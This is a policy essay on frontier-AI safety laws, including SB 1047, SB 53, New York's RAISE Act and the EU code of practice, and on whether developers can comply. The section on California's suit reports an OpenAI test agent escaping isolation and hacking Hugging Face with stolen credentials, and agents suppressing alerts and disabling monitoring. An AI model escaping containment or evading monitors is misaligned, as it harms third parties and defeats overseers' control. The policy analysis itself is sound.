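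The signatures are hard to reconcile with the claim that the code's safety requirements as a whole were infeasible, though they do not prove that each company can do everything the code requires. Signatories could expect a simpler relationship with the AI Office, and several duties leave so much to the provider's judgment that a company could sign without knowing how strictly the Office would interpret them. Mistral's signature is also relevant to open models, because the company publishes the weights of many of its models.

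Meta announced on July 18 that it would not sign the code. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*, Kaplan wrote that the code introduced "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. He added that this overreach would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the companies that wanted to build on it. He no longer called the requirements technically infeasible, perhaps because the chairs had by then dropped the numerical targets, including the one for licensees that no open-weight developer could have met. Or Meta may have thought a legal argument more useful, since it could repeat that argument to a regulator or a court without having to show which measure was impossible.

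Meta refused to sign the code, so it did not have to use the code's methods, but it still had to meet the underlying duties in the AI Act and would have to show the AI Office in some other way that it had done so. Those duties became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

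## What developers did once similar duties became law

SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can know how well developers would have complied with it. But the largest developers had promised to do much of the same work before Wiener introduced the bill, and California and the EU have since made part of that work compulsory. The companies' response to those laws is better evidence of their abilities than predictions made in 2024.

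### Promises before any law

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, voluntarily promised at the White House in July 2023 to have employees and outsiders attack new models before release, to protect unreleased weights, and to report publicly what their models could and could not do. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

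Wiener cited these promises to show that SB 1047 asked for nothing impractical. They suggested that companies expected to be able to run the tests, but not that the results would give the assurance a law demands. Companies can also easily make promises that nobody will check, as Wiener knew. After the veto, his office quoted him as saying that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

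The companies kept their promises unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero may mean that a company did nothing, or only that it published nothing. Still, when one company keeps a promise, a rival with similar resources that does not can hardly argue that keeping it is technically infeasible.

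Delays in publishing are also hard to attribute to technical infeasibility, since xAI and Google both eventually produced the documents in question. By the Seoul deadline, xAI had published only a draft framework. It set itself a May 2025 deadline for the final version but finished it in August. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first report on the model's testing about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company denied.

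### The California expert report

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group published its final report on June 17, 2025.

The group recommended that companies disclose their safety practices and test results, that outsiders check them, and that governments collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers. It did not conclude that developers were unable to assess their models. Senator Scott Wiener summarised the recommended approach with the group's phrase "trust, but verify" in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from his office. The release also quoted the group's finding that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown since its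 draft in March, partly because of what developers had reported.

The group's recommendation of disclosure addresses a different objection from the one Li made in 2024. She had written that no developer can predict every use of a model, which is a reason not to hold developers responsible for every use but doesn't justify letting them keep their tests secret. Recommending disclosure meant the group could ask for evidence without first deciding how much assurance the evidence had to provide.

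### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener turned the recommendations into SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish a report with each new frontier model.

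New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with provisions modelled on SB 53. The new version takes effect in January 2027, so developers' ability to comply with it has not yet been tested.

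| Duty | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Write, follow and publish, with redactions | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
| Risk assessment | Required before release, with repeatable test records | Publish summaries of assessments made under the company's own framework | Much as in SB 53 |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No ban | No ban |
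| Ability to shut a model down | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | Not required; the company discloses how it uses outside assessors | Not required |
| Protection of weights | Required before training | Company describes its practices and follows them | Much as in SB 53 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
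| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 kept weaker versions of SB 1047's duties to write a plan, test and report incidents, but dropped the duties that depended on somebody judging a model safe enough. According to Wiener's office, SB 53 also creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause.

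### Why legislators dropped the other duties

The recorded reason for delaying audits was feasibility. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, proposed yearly audits of whether developers had followed their own protocols. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give what the staff called "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The later date resolved the critics' objection that there were too few auditors. Legislators still removed the audits before passing the bill in September. A shortage in 2025 does not explain dropping a duty that would have begun five years later, so cost or politics probably played a part.

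The committee proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down models under their control, and emphasised that the bill, unlike SB 1047, did not require them to have that ability. The committee's summary gave no technical reason for this, and none would have been convincing, because the clause covered only models the developer controlled, and developers can shut those down. The final law left out the disclosure requirement as well.

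On the ban on releasing dangerous models, the committee wrote that critics thought too little was known to justify regulation. It quoted the first *International AI Safety Report* on the dilemma this creates. Acting early on weak evidence may impose useless measures, but waiting for strong evidence may leave no time to act. The committee responded with a law that would produce evidence. Its July draft required a developer that released a model posing a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons for doing so. SB 1047 would have required the developer to withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable.

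Governor Hochul explained the changes mainly as a way to give New York and California a common standard. That reason for copying California's law doesn't depend on what developers are able to do.

### The first year under SB 53

The large developers were able to produce the documents. Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, before the law took effect and only 16 months after the final vote on SB 1047. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI also had published frameworks. The few predictions that developers could not write such plans now look wrong. Critics had mostly doubted that the plans could provide the assurance SB 1047 demanded, which SB 53 does not require.

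The law requires a company to keep the promises in its framework but doesn't specify what those promises must be. Suppose one company's framework promises to withhold any model that completes more than 40 of 200 dangerous tasks, while another promises to "take the results into account". If both release models that complete 60, only the first company has broken the law, even though the models may be equally dangerous. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise against the specific promise, although it is more useful to the public.

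In February 2026, *Fortune* reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first prominent accusation under the law. OpenAI had classed the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and its framework appeared to require extra safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It had no definitive test of that ability and relied on indirect tests and staff judgment.

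OpenAI's reply shows where the science still limits a law of this kind. The company could write the rule and run tests, but it could not measure well the model capability that determined whether the rule applied. A court deciding the case would first have to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote and could change.

Companies have rewritten such documents. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 the company dropped that commitment, arguing that a pause by one company would do little good if its rivals continued. It added that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for a company to achieve alone. Its example was security against the best-equipped governments, which RAND researchers had described in 2024 as not yet possible. SB 53 permits such changes if the company publishes the new version and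 its reasons within 30 days.

This infeasibility argument came from a developer that supported regulation, and it was more precise than most of those in the 2024 letters. The developer named the safeguard and the attacker and cited a published assessment. The argument applied only to the strictest level of security, so it was not a reason to abandon ordinary protection of the weights.

Independent reviewers have found weaknesses in developers' safety work. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI an overall C+, the highest grade it awarded, and gave no company better than a D for its plans to keep control of highly capable systems. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and its grades partly reflect its view of the danger. METR, which has worked with Anthropic on safety testing, found much to criticise in the company's 2026 risk report but agreed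 that the current risk was low.

Cotra thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' claims about risk. She points out that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Under SB 53, an outsider can check whether Anthropic published a risk assessment and sometimes whether it followed its own procedure, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether the assessment's conclusion is true.

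### Enforcement in Europe

The European Commission has stronger powers than California. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, test the model, and require changes. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the market and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a €300 million fine, several hundred times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

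These powers had existed for only four months by early December, too short to judge them by their results. The Commission opened proceedings against X under its rules for online platforms in December 2023 and took two years to reach its first fine. Providers of models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The signatures on the code are no evidence of how the Office will react when a company's own assessment looks too generous.

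### California's suit against OpenAI

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI agent it was testing had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. The agent had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

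The complaint's two main claims are that OpenAI became a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that its promises about safety and security were deceptive. Under California law, a public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares.

Foreseeability is central to the first claim. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). It bases this on OpenAI's decision to test its models in a flawed way and without proper oversight (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, 2026). Bonta said the attack was only one of 80 known incidents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested its technology without "the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public"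 (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The word "knowingly" will matter. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta would probably have to show that OpenAI had similar knowledge before July.

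OpenAI has answered that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and set up a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions or goals. The first point could help OpenAI, because failing to keep an agent within its instructions was not careless if no lab knows how to do it. It could equally hurt OpenAI, because the danger was foreseeable if every lab knew that agents sometimes break out, and a careful tester would then have relied on stronger barriers around the agent. SB 1047's February draft counted a risk as foreseeable once a developer of a comparable model had identified it.

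Engineers can build better barriers without any new understanding of AI. They can run a test on computers with no internet connection, remove working passwords from those computers, and have a person watch for unusual activity. But some tests need a network, and people cannot read everything that many fast agents do. Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A court would have to decide which precautions were available and whether their benefits outweighed their drawbacks, as it would have under SB 1047's "reasonable care" standard.

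California did not need SB 1047 to bring this suit, which supports the 2024 argument that developers already faced liability under general law. But the state sued four months after the attack. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack as a loss of control, because the enacted law counts such an incident only if it causes death or injury, while the July 2025 draft also counted property damage. An agent that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can be reportable without any injury, but only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

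A company that publishes a false description of its safeguards can be sued for deception, a risk beyond SB 53's $1 million penalty. This gives companies a reason to describe their safeguards honestly, but it may also encourage them to say less.

### New proposals from the developers

Two weeks after the suit, Anthropic's chief executive called for laws stricter than SB 1047. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and control over the pace of the whole industry.

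*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the rules proposed by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. Companies would assess risk whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test every frontier model for risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions.

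In July 2024, Anthropic asked California's legislators to sharply limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Amodei now wants government to have such power over training as well, although in June 2024 the California Assembly removed SB 1047's bar on starting to train a model. He writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" and does not claim that tests have become conclusive. He would judge a model by whether its risk is acceptable, as SB 1047 did.

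Amodei also wants to keep liability alongside the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that AI companies should answer for harms "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", and that complying with a statute should not protect them. SB 1047's opponents had called the reasonable-care standard impractical, but Amodei presumably thinks his company can meet it.

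Amodei suggests a speed limit, a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives its length as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days. If a company produces a new generation every 120 days, and each one starts work on its successor at once, a 90-day wait could lengthen the cycle to 210 days. The speed limit avoids much of the uncertainty about testing, because an inspector could check compliance from computer logs without having to prove that the model was dangerous. Somebody would still have to decide which models were "significantly" more capable.

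On November 30, other developers also called for limits. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of intelligence. They argued for a limit on what companies may build by warning that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", a sentence that critics of regulation could have used in 2024 to argue that testing was pointless.

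Making promises is still easier for developers than complying with rules. The labs had signed another voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, and VandeHei and Allen noted that 11 weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Anthropic has made some sacrifices, such as postponing the training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

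Anthropic had also lobbied for less strict rules than Amodei proposed in his essay. In October, Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates complained that evaluators would need no licence, that the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, and that the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was imprecise and promised to change it. In his essay, Amodei asked for licensed evaluators and a lower bar for blocking a model, and wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

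SB 53 left out the shutdown duty, but legislators are discussing it again. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the labs. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum and treat AI systems that improve themselves as a separate source of catastrophic risk.

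### What opponents argue now

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain, but he did not say that the tests were impossible. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that the proposals impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use. Andreessen Horowitz had made a similar argument for start-ups in 2024.

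His point about fixed costs is correct as arithmetic. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.1 percent for one that earns $20 billion. The burden relative to revenue would be greatest for a company just above a law's threshold. His point about small custom models is weaker, because Amodei's proposals concern frontier models and SB 53 puts most of its duties on companies with large revenues. It would be stronger if legislators extended the rules to smaller models. Some safety advocates want this because users can download such models and remove their safeguards.

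In September, Sacks argued that product liability should discipline AI companies instead of a system of official approval, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He also said that developers were responsible for making their technology safe and described the fear of AI as "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Both positions assume that developers can take useful precautions. Liability can also be stricter than SB 1047 was, since under some product liability rules a company pays for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

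Amodei himself uses the word "infeasible," but about stopping or pausing AI development altogether. His reasons are the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would get ahead. This claim is about governments and competition, so testing a model could not settle it.

People who want stricter laws now make the technical argument. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an article for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) criticises plans that would let a company deploy a model once it convinces outside auditors that the model is safe. Westover writes that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to argue convincingly that a model with dangerous abilities is safe. Auditors would therefore have to make judgments without a principled basis while companies pressed them to approve, and Westover expects that dangerous models would reach the public with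 the auditors' approval.

Opponents of SB 1047 had started from a similar premise and concluded that California should not demand assurance, which would have let developers proceed even when nobody could tell whether a model was safe. Westover concludes instead that governments should slow development until a science of risk assessment exists. He suggests rules that officials could enforce without such a science, such as forbidding companies to use models less than six months old in AI research, or capping the computing power they use for that research.
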